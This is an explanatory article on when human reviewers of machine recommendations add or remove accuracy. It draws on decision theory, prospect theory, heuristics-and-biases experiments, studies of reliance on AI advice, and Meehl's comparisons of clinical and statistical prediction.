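# Human review of machine recommendations: what decision research says about when it adds error and when it helps

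## What a human reviewer adds to a machine's recommendation, and how to measure it

In human review of machine recommendations, a computer system proposes a decision about a case and a person accepts or changes it. For example, a judge might see a risk score before deciding on bail, or a radiologist might see a program's estimate of whether a scan shows disease. Organisations use human review largely because they expect the person to catch the machine's mistakes. Psychologists, economists, physicians and computer scientists have tested this expectation in laboratories, courts and hospitals.

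### What counts as a human in the loop

Lawyers and engineers often call the reviewer a "human in the loop". In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) deliberately define the phrase narrowly, as an individual who takes part in one particular decision made together with an algorithm. This excludes the engineers who design the system and the inspectors who evaluate it afterwards. Review involves a still narrower sense, a person who sees a machine's recommendation and can accept or change it. The paper's example of a system with no human in the loop is a company whose software scans résumés and interview videos and rejects applicants without anybody looking. If an employee can change or approve even one rejection, there is a human in the loop, whether or not the employee does it well. Other writers count only "meaningful" involvement, which excludes a person who automatically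 approves whatever appears on the screen, but that definition assumes the reviewer makes a difference, which is what experiments need to test.

Machine-learning engineers also use the phrase for people who label examples or rate outputs so that a model can learn from them, which shapes how it treats later cases in general. Research on overrides (decisions to depart from the machine's recommendation) concerns reviewers, who decide individual cases after the model has been trained.

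*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) distinguishes three degrees of human review: trivial monitoring, a single action at the end of the process, and involved interaction between person and machine. Organisations also keep people in the loop for reasons other than accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles, including giving somebody responsibility for the outcome and respecting the dignity of the person whose case it is. A reviewer who never corrects an error might still serve those purposes. Whether reviewers do correct errors is a separate question that can be tested quantitatively. The test must also count the reviewer's own mistakes. The working definition of effective oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) covers the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those that come from the machine.

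### Two kinds of decision theory, two kinds of error

Normative decision theory studies how a rational person ought to choose. Its standard answer is to maximise expected utility, which means choosing the option whose possible outcomes have the highest total value when each is weighted by its probability. Descriptive decision theory studies how people do choose, including how they regularly depart from that standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), expected utility still has wide support as a norm, though few now regard it as an accurate description of behaviour. Research on human review needs both theories to compare the weight people give a recommendation with the weight it deserves.

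Judgements can go wrong through bias, which is error in a consistent direction, or through noise, which is unwanted scatter between judgements of the same case. Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, recalls an insurance company whose executives expected about 10 percent variability among underwriters assessing the same risk. The real figure was nearer 55 percent. Kahneman, a psychologist who spent most of his career on bias, gives the relation between the two in one line:

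mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Each error is the average error b, called the bias, plus a deviation n from that average, so its square is b² + 2bn + n². The deviations average to zero over all the judgements, so the middle term vanishes and the mean squared error equals the square of the bias plus the mean square of the deviations.

Because mean squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, reviewers can remove a program's bias and still make its estimates worse. Suppose a program's estimates of how long patients will stay in hospital are always 4 days too short, which gives a mean squared error of 16. Reviewers notice the pattern and add days. Their revised estimates are right on average, but the errors have a standard deviation of 5 days. The reviewers have corrected a real fault in the program, but the mean squared error has risen to 25.

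An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answers by giving the same case to several reviewers and seeing how much their judgments vary. If one reviewer accepts a yes-or-no recommendation and another overrides it, one of them is wrong.

### Why free advice should not hurt

A machine's recommendation adds to what a reviewer already knows, and for an ideal reasoner this addition can never lower the expected payoff. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967, answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why someone betting on a horse should prefer a probability based on more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions of the argument to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage.

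The idea behind the proof is simple. Without the new evidence, the reasoner must pick one act, and that act has to serve whatever the evidence would have shown. With the evidence, she can pick the best act for each possible result separately. Let f(j, k) be the expected utility of act j if result k appears, multiplied by the probability of result k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the value of choosing after seeing the result, and the right side is the value of choosing without seeing it. The left side is never smaller, because someone who has seen the result can still pick the act she would have chosen without it, which gives exactly the right side. The two sides are equal only when one act is best for every result.

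Good's theorem depends on several assumptions. It assumes that the evidence is free, so it does not account for the time a reviewer spends reading a recommendation. It also assumes that the reasoner is Bayesian, meaning that she updates her beliefs on the evidence as probability theory requires. *Can free evidence be bad?*, by Bradley and Steele, shows that the theorem does not extend to people whose beliefs are too imprecise to express as a single probability, so a reviewer with no definite view of a machine's reliability may have a good reason to ignore the machine. Finally, Good's proof calculates expected utility from the reasoner's own probabilities, which must be correct for her to do better in fact and not just in her own estimation. According to *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026), she must therefore know how reliable the machine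 is, how reliable she is herself, and when both tend to be wrong together.

The last of these is easy to get wrong, and one of their examples shows why it matters. A disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and a program each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. After one flag from either, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both raise a flag and they draw on independent evidence, the probability rises to 83.1%. If treatment makes sense only when disease is more likely than not, the second flag is very valuable because it can change the doctor's decision, which a single flag never does.

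If the program instead reads the same scan as the doctor and flags exactly the patients she flags, its agreement adds no information, and the probability that a flagged patient is ill stays at 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the agreement for independent confirmation will still put the probability at 83.1% and treat, and more than nine in ten of the patients she treats will be healthy. Without the program, she would have treated none of them. Amin and colleagues call this mistake correlation neglect.

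They also show that, for squared error and some related measures of loss, the effect of advice on a person's performance splits exactly into two parts:

gain from advice = value of the machine's information beyond what the person knows − penalty for misusing it

If reading a machine's advice takes negligible time and effort, a person who uses it as well as possible will do no worse on average than without it. So when people do worse with the advice, the fault lies in how they use it, and the reviewer's psychology matters as much as the machine's quality. Automation bias is giving a machine's output too much weight, so that its errors get through. Automation neglect is giving it too little weight relative to one's own judgement.

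### Corrections against spoilings

None of this tells an organisation whether its reviewers are earning their keep. For that, three quantities are enough. Let a be the machine's accuracy, the share of cases in which its recommendation is right. Let c be the correction rate, the share of the machine's wrong recommendations that the reviewer puts right. Let s be the spoiling rate, the share of its right recommendations that the reviewer turns into errors. The machine is wrong in a share 1 − a of cases, and the reviewer rescues (1 − a)c. It is right in a share a, and she ruins a·s. Hence

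accuracy after review = a + (1 − a)c − a·s

and review improves on the machine alone only if (1 − a)c exceeds a·s.

A reviewer who corrects half of the machine's errors (c = 0.5) and makes one in twenty of its right answers wrong (s = 0.05) seems fairly good. The table shows how she changes the results for 1,000 cases as the machine improves while c and s stay the same.

| Machine accuracy | Errors put right | Right answers spoiled | Net change | Accuracy after review |
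|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 100 | 40 | +60 | 86.0% |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | +5 | 90.5% |
| 95% | 25 | 47.5 | −22.5 | 92.75% |
| 99% | 5 | 49.5 | −44.5 | 94.55% |

When the machine is 80% accurate, the reviewer raises accuracy by 6 percentage points, but when it is 95% accurate, she lowers it by 2.25. The break-even point is a machine accuracy of c/(c + s), about 91%, where c is the share of the machine's errors she corrects and s is the share of its right answers she spoils. Her skill and diligence stay the same, but a more accurate machine leaves her fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. An organisation that tracked only its final decisions would not notice the change, because their accuracy keeps rising as the machine improves. It could detect the change by tracking how often her overrides are right. On a yes-or-no task, 71% of them are right when the machine is 80% accurate,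 and 34% when it is 95% accurate.

The inequality counts all errors equally, but they are seldom equally serious. With the machine at 95%, the reviewer in the table still does more good than harm if the errors she removes are, on average, more than 1.9 times as serious as the ones she introduces. A clinic that considers missed tumours much worse than false alarms could reasonably keep her as a reviewer, provided the errors she catches are the missed tumours.

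A more serious objection is that real reviewers change as the machine improves. A reviewer might learn to defer more often. With the machine at 95% accuracy and her correction rate still at one half, her review would improve accuracy only if her spoiling rate fell below about 2.6%. But her correction rate may also fall. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that better accuracy makes the remaining errors rarer, and that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the machine improves. If these effects are large, the lower rows of the table overstate how well the reviewer does.

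Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model in which person and machine each average a number of clues from a common pool, and the person ignores the overlap. Suppose the person already has two thirds of the machine's clues, and her own evidence is as precise (in the statistical sense, the inverse of variance) as what was known beforehand. Their formulas then imply that the two together do better than either alone only when the machine's precision is between about 0.67 and 1.1 times hers. Below that range the machine's advice makes her judgment worse, and above it the machine does better without her. A perfect Bayesian would gain at every level of machine precision, so the upper limit comes entirely from her misuse of the advice.

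Much of the research uses other terms for these quantities. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. On a yes-or-no task, a low correction rate is over-reliance and a high spoiling rate is under-reliance, and a reviewer can have both. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this usage leads to contradictions. A team that does worse than the machine alone seems to rely on it too little, but researchers who look for the source of the loss often find people accepting the machine's mistakes.

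Their remedy is to separate how often the person follows the machine when the two disagree from whether she follows it in the right cases. They compare her score with those of two rational decision-makers who see the same information, one free to choose and the other required to follow the machine exactly as often as she does. The first gap minus the second is the loss from relying on the machine too much or too little. The second gap is the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad. A reviewer's main contribution is the ability to tell them apart. Someone who overrides yes-or-no recommendations at random corrects wrong ones and spoils right ones at the same rate, so she makes things worse whenever the machine is right more than half the time.

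An experimenter can count corrections and spoilings from the recommendations, the final decisions and the truth. Explaining them also requires a record of what the person thought before she saw the advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term over-reliance only for cases where a person was right at first, received wrong advice and changed her mind. If she had already made the same mistake on her own, her agreement with the machine is no evidence that it swayed her. The correction rate is equally low in both situations, but the remedy would be different.

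### Better than the person, or better than both

The arithmetic compares the reviewed machine with the machine alone. Many studies instead compare people who have the machine's help with people who do not. Augmentation means that a person does better with the machine than without it. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, means that the person with the machine also does better than the machine alone. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* stresses that a study that does not test the machine alone cannot detect cases in which people improve with its help but still do worse than it would alone.

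*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with a machine did better than people alone (augmentation) but not better than the more accurate of the two working alone (complementarity). In one experiment, participants had to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the machine alone 73%, and people who saw the machine's prediction 69%. Seeing the prediction therefore raised people's accuracy by 14 points, but left it 4 points below the machine's. If the machine was equally accurate on the cases people reviewed, they must have rejected at least 5.5% of its right answers, even if they corrected none of its wrong ones. The 14-point gain may be the figure that matters where the law or ethics rules out full automation, while the 4-point loss shows how much accuracy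 the reviewer takes away where the machine could have decided alone.

The same experimenters ran a bird-identification task with the same interface, the same pool of participants and a machine that was again 73% accurate. People alone scored 81%, and people using the machine scored 90%. By the same arithmetic, the participants must have corrected at least 63% of the machine's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer over the machine's. The comparison is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the hotel-review and bird tasks differ in many other ways.

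## Choice experiments that expected utility theory failed to predict

A reviewer who accepts or overrides a recommendation cannot be sure whether the machine is right, so she is choosing under uncertainty. Since the 1950s, economists and psychologists have studied such choices, often with lotteries, because experimenters can state the prizes and probabilities exactly. Many of the choices people made differed from the predictions of expected utility theory. These differences follow patterns, some of which bear on when a reviewer will override.

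### Expected utility and the independence condition

The experiments mostly tested subjective expected utility, a theory that Leonard Savage set out in 1954. A person attaches to each outcome x a utility u(x), which measures how much she wants it, and to each event E a probability P(E), which measures how confident she is that it will happen. If act f leads to outcome xᵢ in event Eᵢ, its value to her is

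U(f) = Σᵢ P(Eᵢ) · u(xᵢ)

and she prefers whichever act has the higher value. The probabilities may be her own opinions, but where she knows the objective chances, as in a lottery, the usual assumption is that she adopts them.

Decision theorists also use choices between lotteries to assign numbers to utilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a person prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam scores 0 and Cardiff scores 1, Bangkok scores 0.75. This method works only if she values lotteries by their expected utility.

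One way to check is through a consequence of the theory called independence. Suppose a person likes lottery P at least as much as lottery Q. Now let chance decide whether she plays the lottery she picked or some third lottery R. Since R is the same whichever she picked, it should not affect her ranking. Writing ≽ for "is at least as good, in her view, as", and λ for the probability that she gets to play her pick,

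P ≽ Q if and only if λP + (1 − λ)R ≽ λQ + (1 − λ)R

for any λ above 0. Anyone who maximises expected utility satisfies this, because mixing in R adds the same amount, (1 − λ)U(R), to both sides.

### Allais's lotteries and Ellsberg's urn

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two pairs of lotteries and claimed that many people choose from them in a way that breaks the independence condition. The reason is easiest to see with a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

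| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people offered A or B take A, the certain $1 million. Many of the same people take D when offered C or D, since a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. Each pair differs only on the first eleven tickets, where A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Somebody who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

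The utilities give the same result. Preferring A to B means that

u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.89·u($1m) + 0.01·u($0)

and subtracting 0.89·u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11·u($1m) > 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0)

Preferring D to C means that 0.10·u($5m) + 0.90·u($0) is greater than 0.11·u($1m) + 0.89·u($0). Subtracting 0.89·u($0) from both sides shows that 0.10·u($5m) + 0.01·u($0) is greater than 0.11·u($1m), which is the reverse of the earlier inequality. No assignment of utilities satisfies both inequalities, however cautious or greedy the person is.

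The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky later found this pattern in 17 of 29 subjects (59%), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Experience with money does not seem to remove it. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers a similar pair of problems, with payments that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, 68% preferred a certain $25,000 to a bet that could pay $25,000, $75,000 or nothing. Both options paid $25,000 if the index failed to rise by 30 points. The second problem removed that shared payment, and 77% preferred the riskier option. In all, 53% of the managers chose the certain $25,000 in the first problem and the riskier option in the second, which violates independence.

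The contradiction depends on describing the outcomes purely as sums of money. A person who draws ticket 1 after choosing B has given up a certain million, and she may feel worse about her $0 than someone who draws the same ticket after choosing D. If the two $0 outcomes differ for her, she can prefer both A and D without contradicting herself. Similarly, reviewers may regard a mistake they made by following a machine differently from one they made by overriding it.

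In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg challenged another of the theory's assumptions, that people's choices reflect definite probabilities. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most of Ellsberg's subjects would rather bet $100 on red than on black, which implies that they think red is more likely. Most would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which implies that they think black is more likely. They seem to prefer known chances to unknown ones, a tendency called ambiguity aversion. But Tversky and Kahneman cite evidence that people often prefer a bet on an event in their own area of competence to a matched bet on pure chance, even though the chance event has the clearer probability. These tendencies could conflict when a reviewer chooses between a machine whose odds of error are known from a published rate and her own judgement in her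 area of competence.

### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory in 1979 as a description of choices like these, and revised it in 1992. In both versions people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often their present position, and not by the total wealth they would end up with. The 1992 paper describes how much a gain or loss of x matters with the formulas

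v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses

The exponent below 1 means each extra dollar matters slightly less than the one before. The factor of 2.25 means a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases, a pattern called loss aversion.

People also act as if they had replaced each probability p with a decision weight, w(p):

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

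where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The weights exceed the probabilities when the probabilities are small and fall short of them when they are moderate or large. The 1979 version weighted each outcome's probability separately, which could imply choosing a lottery that was plainly worse than the alternative. The 1992 version avoids this by weighting the cumulative chance of doing at least as well, or at least as badly, as each outcome.

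In three one-hour sessions, 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford used a computer to choose between gambles and a series of certain amounts, which showed how much each gamble was worth to them. Their median value for a 5% chance of $100 was $14, almost three times its expected value, but for a 95% chance it was only $78. To escape a 95% chance of losing $100, the median student would pay no more than about $84, although the expected loss was $95. The students were also loss averse. In bets with even chances, the median gain they required before they would risk losing $100 was about $202.

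The weights may explain why a guaranteed $1 million is so attractive in Allais's first pair. For gains, raising a probability from 0.99 to 1 adds about 0.088 to the decision weight, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.11 adds only 0.009. Yet the estimated parameters do not reproduce Allais's pattern at his stakes. With those weights, a person chooses both A and D only if she values $5 million about 1.05 to 1.47 times as much as $1 million. With the estimated exponent of 0.88, she values $5 million 4.1 times as much, so she would choose B. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the exponent from gambles of at most $400 and found the weighting formula a good approximation for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, which leaves out 0.99. The theory can accommodate the Allais choices, but these estimates should not be applied to every other decision.

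### A reviewer who overrides a machine that is usually right

With that caution, the weights can show how a reviewer might come to override good advice. In a hypothetical case, a machine gives a yes-or-no recommendation that is wrong with probability 0.1, and the reviewer has no evidence of her own. She will feel six times as bad if she follows a wrong recommendation as she will if she overrides a right one, perhaps because she would feel she had failed at her only task.

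Following the machine has an expected loss of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and overriding it has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so she should follow it. Under prospect theory, she multiplies each loss by a decision weight rather than its probability. The 1992 formula for losses turns 0.1 into 0.170 and 0.9 into 0.775, so the weighted loss is 0.170 × 6 = 1.02 for following and 0.775 for overriding. She therefore overrides the machine, and will be wrong nine times in ten. Loss aversion doesn't affect this choice, because both options involve only losses and the factor of 2.25 cancels out.

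Counting errors made by following the machine as six times as bad is not a mistake in expected utility theory, which leaves people free to care about outcomes as they please. The departure comes from the weights alone. They lower the point at which she switches from following to overriding, and the gap widens as the machine improves:

| Machine accuracy | Override if an error from following feels this many times worse: by expected loss | By the 1992 weights |
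|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 19 | 7.6 |

A reviewer who would be blamed for departing from the machine has the opposite feelings, and would follow it on either calculation. The reviewer in the example also knows the machine's error rate, but real reviewers often have to estimate how likely a recommendation is to be wrong, and they can make other errors in doing so.

### Anchors and base rates

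*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes many of the best-known experiments on judging probabilities and quantities. It attributes people's errors in these experiments to rules of thumb that usually work well, a qualification that later defenders of simple rules have emphasized.

One such rule is to start from an available number and adjust it. The adjustment is usually too small, so the answer stays close to the starting point, or anchor. Experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect of this irrelevant number.

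Subjects can also supply the anchor themselves. High-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, or the same product written in ascending order. Presumably they multiplied the first few numbers and guessed the rest. The correct answer is 40,320, but the median guess was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one.

Unlike the wheel, a machine's estimate carries information, so a reviewer may be right to move towards it. Anchoring becomes an error when she stays closer to the starting number than the evidence warrants. If she sees the machine's estimate first and then adjusts it for what she knows, she will probably adjust too little, which is automation bias. If she forms her own estimate first, that becomes the anchor, and adjusting too little towards the machine's estimate is automation neglect. The same habit could therefore produce either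 error, depending on whether the software shows the machine's estimate before or after she forms her own.

The other error concerns base rates, or how common something is before one looks at the particular case. Subjects read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged the probability that each described an engineer. Some were told that the 100 included 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a sketch equal the odds beforehand multiplied by how much better the sketch fits an engineer than a lawyer. Both groups read the same sketches, so this multiplier is the same for both, and their final odds should differ by a factor of (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44. But the two groups gave essentially the same probabilities.

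One sketch, of a capable and well-liked married man named Dick, was written to give no information about his profession. Subjects put the probability that he was an engineer at 0.5, whether the group was 70% engineers or 30%. Those who received no sketch correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3. Subjects evidently understood the proportions but ignored them when given a description, even an uninformative one.

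This error can have serious consequences in medicine. In the earlier example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand, a flag from the program raised the probability of disease to only 6.5%. A doctor who ignored the base rate and assumed the patient was as likely to be ill as healthy before the flag would put it at 98.6%. A reviewer can also overlook a machine's track record by thinking about how well the recommendation fits the patient instead of how often such recommendations have been right.

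People can also give new evidence too little weight. In another problem from the 1974 paper, an urn holds red and white balls, two thirds of one colour and one third of the other, and people judge whether most are red. Each red ball drawn doubles the odds that most are red, and each white ball halves them. Four reds and one white therefore give odds of 8 to 1, while twelve reds and eight whites give 16 to 1. Most people thought the smaller sample was stronger evidence because it had a higher proportion of reds, and their odds were generally much less extreme than the correct ones. A reviewer who judges a machine by its last five cases might make the same mistake about sample size. It is also hard for her to judge how her own evidence overlaps with the machine's, a problem radiologists face when they read X-rays alongside a program.

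### Fitting the theory to people who take a machine's advice

Wang, Lu and Yin (2022), in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, tested which of these ideas describe people who are given a machine's advice. They analysed decisions by 404 workers recruited online. For each of 40 loan applications, the worker predicted whether the borrower would default. A machine gave its own prediction and its confidence, and the worker could accept or reject the prediction. The researchers calibrated the confidence scores, so that predictions made with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time, and told the workers this. A correct answer earned 10 points. A wrong one lost 5 points in the low-penalty group and 20 in the high-penalty group. Workers did not learn the results during the task.

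The size of the penalty should not have affected which answer people preferred. Let b be a worker's belief that the recommendation is right, and let β be the penalty as a multiple of the reward. Accepting is worth b − β(1 − b), rejecting is worth (1 − b) − βb, and the difference is

(1 + β)(2b − 1)

which is positive whenever b is above one half. Someone who wants as many points as possible should give the answer she thinks more likely to be right, whether a mistake costs 5 points or 20.

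Wang and colleagues compared two-stage models. A worker first values accepting and rejecting, using either her beliefs as they are or a weighting function that distorts them, and then picks an action with some randomness. The best models also let her own opinion of the loan affect both stages, and moved her confidence and the machine's towards 50% before combining them. A parameter k governed the distortion, with k = 1 meaning none. The estimated k was 1.99 in the low-penalty group, which alone would turn a belief of 0.8 into 0.94, and 0.63 in the high-penalty group, which alone would turn it into 0.71. For most combinations of the machine's confidence and the worker's own, the model implied that workers trusted the recommendation less when the penalty for mistakes was high. Workers in the high-penalty group also relied more on whether the machine agreed with them.

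An estimated k of 1.99 does not by itself show that people exaggerated the machine's confidence. In the best model, moving both confidences towards 50% multiplies their log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) by a parameter γ, and the distortion then multiplies the combined log-odds by k. Only the product kγ affects people's choices, so the data cannot separate k from γ. The study's comparison of final beliefs avoids this problem because it uses both parameters together.

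There is also little sign that the models needed the distortion. Once they included people's own opinions, distorting the beliefs made no significant difference to their predictions. The best of them only matched a standard logistic regression, which has no psychological theory in it. This weighting function also could not have made anyone prefer the less likely answer, because it leaves 50% at 50% and both kinds of mistake counted equally. The invented reviewer overrode the machine only because one kind of mistake felt much worse than the other. The loan experiment therefore gives good evidence that people weigh a machine's advice against their own opinion, but weaker evidence that they distort probabilities as prospect theory describes. The opinions are also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues inferred them from the answers of 211 other people instead of asking these workers what they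 thought before seeing the advice.

### Whether such behaviour is irrational

Savage himself made the Allais choices when Allais put the problem to him at a Paris symposium in 1952. On reflection, he decided that he had made an error, comparable to holding logically inconsistent beliefs, and changed his preferences to fit the theory. His response suggests testing whether people change their choices when shown that those choices conflict with a principle.

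In a study published in 1968, the decision theorist Kenneth MacCrimmon tested experienced business executives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their choices violated many consequences of expected utility theory, and MacCrimmon gave them arguments for and against the principles they had violated. They tended to correct violations of transitivity (if you prefer X to Y and Y to Z, you should prefer X to Z) and of stochastic dominance (you should not choose a lottery that gives you a worse chance of reaching every prize level). They were much more inclined to stand by choices that violated the theory in the Allais and Ellsberg problems. Slovic and Tversky found similar resistance in 1974.

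Allais thought rationality required a consistent ranking and respect for stochastic dominance, but not independence. Transitivity also has a practical justification that does not depend on anyone's intuitions. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X will pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with and less money. The Allais choices are harder to dismiss as mistakes when thoughtful people keep them after hearing the argument against them. But a 2006 experiment by van de Kuilen and Wakker found that Allais-type violations of expected utility fell significantly when people saw the results of their choices as they went along.

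In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen went further and argued that experiments cannot show people to be irrational. On his view, a theory of good reasoning is justified by fitting ordinary people's untutored judgements, so if experiments find that people reason differently from the theory, the theory is at fault. But Savage and many of the executives regarded some of their own first answers as mistakes, which is hard to explain if untutored judgement is the final standard. Cohen's argument is also weaker when the answer can be checked. Whether a borrower defaults does not depend on anyone's intuitions about reasoning, and a reviewer who overrides a correct prediction has introduced an error whether or not it was rational to override it.

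Her rationality still matters for finding the cause. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that an experiment can attribute poor performance to bias only if it gave participants enough information to work out the best answer in principle. They must know the possible states of the world, the actions open to them, how the experimenter will score the results, and enough about how the information on the screen relates to the truth. With all of that in place, a shortfall can come from:

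- starting with the wrong base rate
- misreading the display
- updating incorrectly on what it shows
- choosing the wrong action given one's beliefs

If the experimenters never told participants the base rate, a bad guess about it looks just like bad reasoning.

Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies of decisions made with a machine's help, published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the task had a right answer and the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information to work out the right answer in at least one condition, and only 7 did so in every condition. Another four described their methods in too little detail to tell. At least 25 of the 39 scored participants by a different rule from the one that determined their pay. Someone paid mainly to avoid missed diagnoses should accept more false alarms, and will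 look biased to a researcher who counts both mistakes equally.

The older experiments meet this standard better than one might expect. Allais's lotteries state every probability and prize, so the dispute is over the principle, not what people knew. The subjects who read about engineers and lawyers could not calculate the right probability for most of the sketches, but comparing the two groups showed that they had neglected the base rate, because the ratio of 5.44 holds however informative a sketch is. The loan workers knew the payoffs and that the confidence scores were calibrated.

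One objection is that the standard is too strict, since professionals bring knowledge to their work that no experimenter could supply. Hullman and colleagues reply that researchers can record each person's own prediction before showing the machine's, and treat the decision as a choice between the two. They also do not expect people to behave like perfect Bayesians, and they accept that a randomised experiment without this information can still show that a machine raised or lowered accuracy, although it cannot show that the people who did worse were biased.

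The correction and spoiling rates are also unaffected, because they only count errors. But if a reviewer spoils right answers because nobody told her how common the disease is or how often the machine errs, the organisation can tell her. If she had those figures and ignored them, as the subjects who read about Dick did, telling her again may not help.

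## Expert judgement compared with simple formulas

If people misjudge cases even when they have the figures they need, an organisation can use a formula to combine the facts instead. Psychologists were comparing experts with formulas long before computers made recommendations. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies that had compared the two methods' predictions about the same people. This research is relevant to human review because an override replaces a formula's answer with a person's judgement.

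### Meehl's comparison and the studies that followed

Meehl distinguished the information behind a prediction from the method used to combine it. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the information in her head, perhaps after talking to colleagues. In the statistical or mechanical method, a fixed procedure turns the information into a prediction, so anyone who applies it to the same information gets the same answer. That information can include an expert's impressions, such as a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn.

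*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes several early studies. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess predicted how 3,000 Illinois prisoners would behave on parole by counting how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were in each man's favour. Prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In 1943 Sarbin used a formula to predict students' college grades from an aptitude score and their high-school record. Counsellors had both numbers, further test results, an eight-page questionnaire and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades significantly worse.

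The gap was widest in Wittman's 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Across all 343 patients, a 30-item scale correctly predicted which of five outcomes a patient would have about 81% of the time, compared with about 45% for psychiatrists. Wittman set the scale's weights by judgement, without fitting them to the data.

Meehl found about 20 such studies, and in all of them the statistical method did at least as well as the experts. (He originally counted one study in the experts' favour, but a corrected analysis made it a tie.) In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove and colleagues (2000) pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. By Grove and Meehl's count, 64 of the studies favoured the formula, 64 were roughly level and 8 favoured the expert. They counted a study as favouring either side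 only if the difference in accuracy was at least as large as that between 50% and 60% of predictions correct.

The experts often had more information than the formula and never had less. Their training and experience made little difference to how well they did against it. The eight studies that favoured the experts had no profession or subject in common, so they don't help an organisation decide where to prefer an expert. Grove and Meehl attributed these results to chance and the experts' extra information.

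The formulas' average advantage of 10% is modest, and in nearly half of the studies the experts did about as well. Grove and Meehl count a tie in the formula's favour because formulas are cheaper. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula. But comparing an expert's prediction with a formula's does not show what happens when the expert sees the formula's answer and can change it.

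### The advantage of consistency

Experts lose accuracy partly through noise. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein cite a study in which two psychiatrists independently diagnosed 426 patients in state hospitals and agreed on the illness only half the time. When two diagnoses differ, at most one is right, so the psychiatrists' average accuracy could not have been above 75%, even if every agreed diagnosis was correct.

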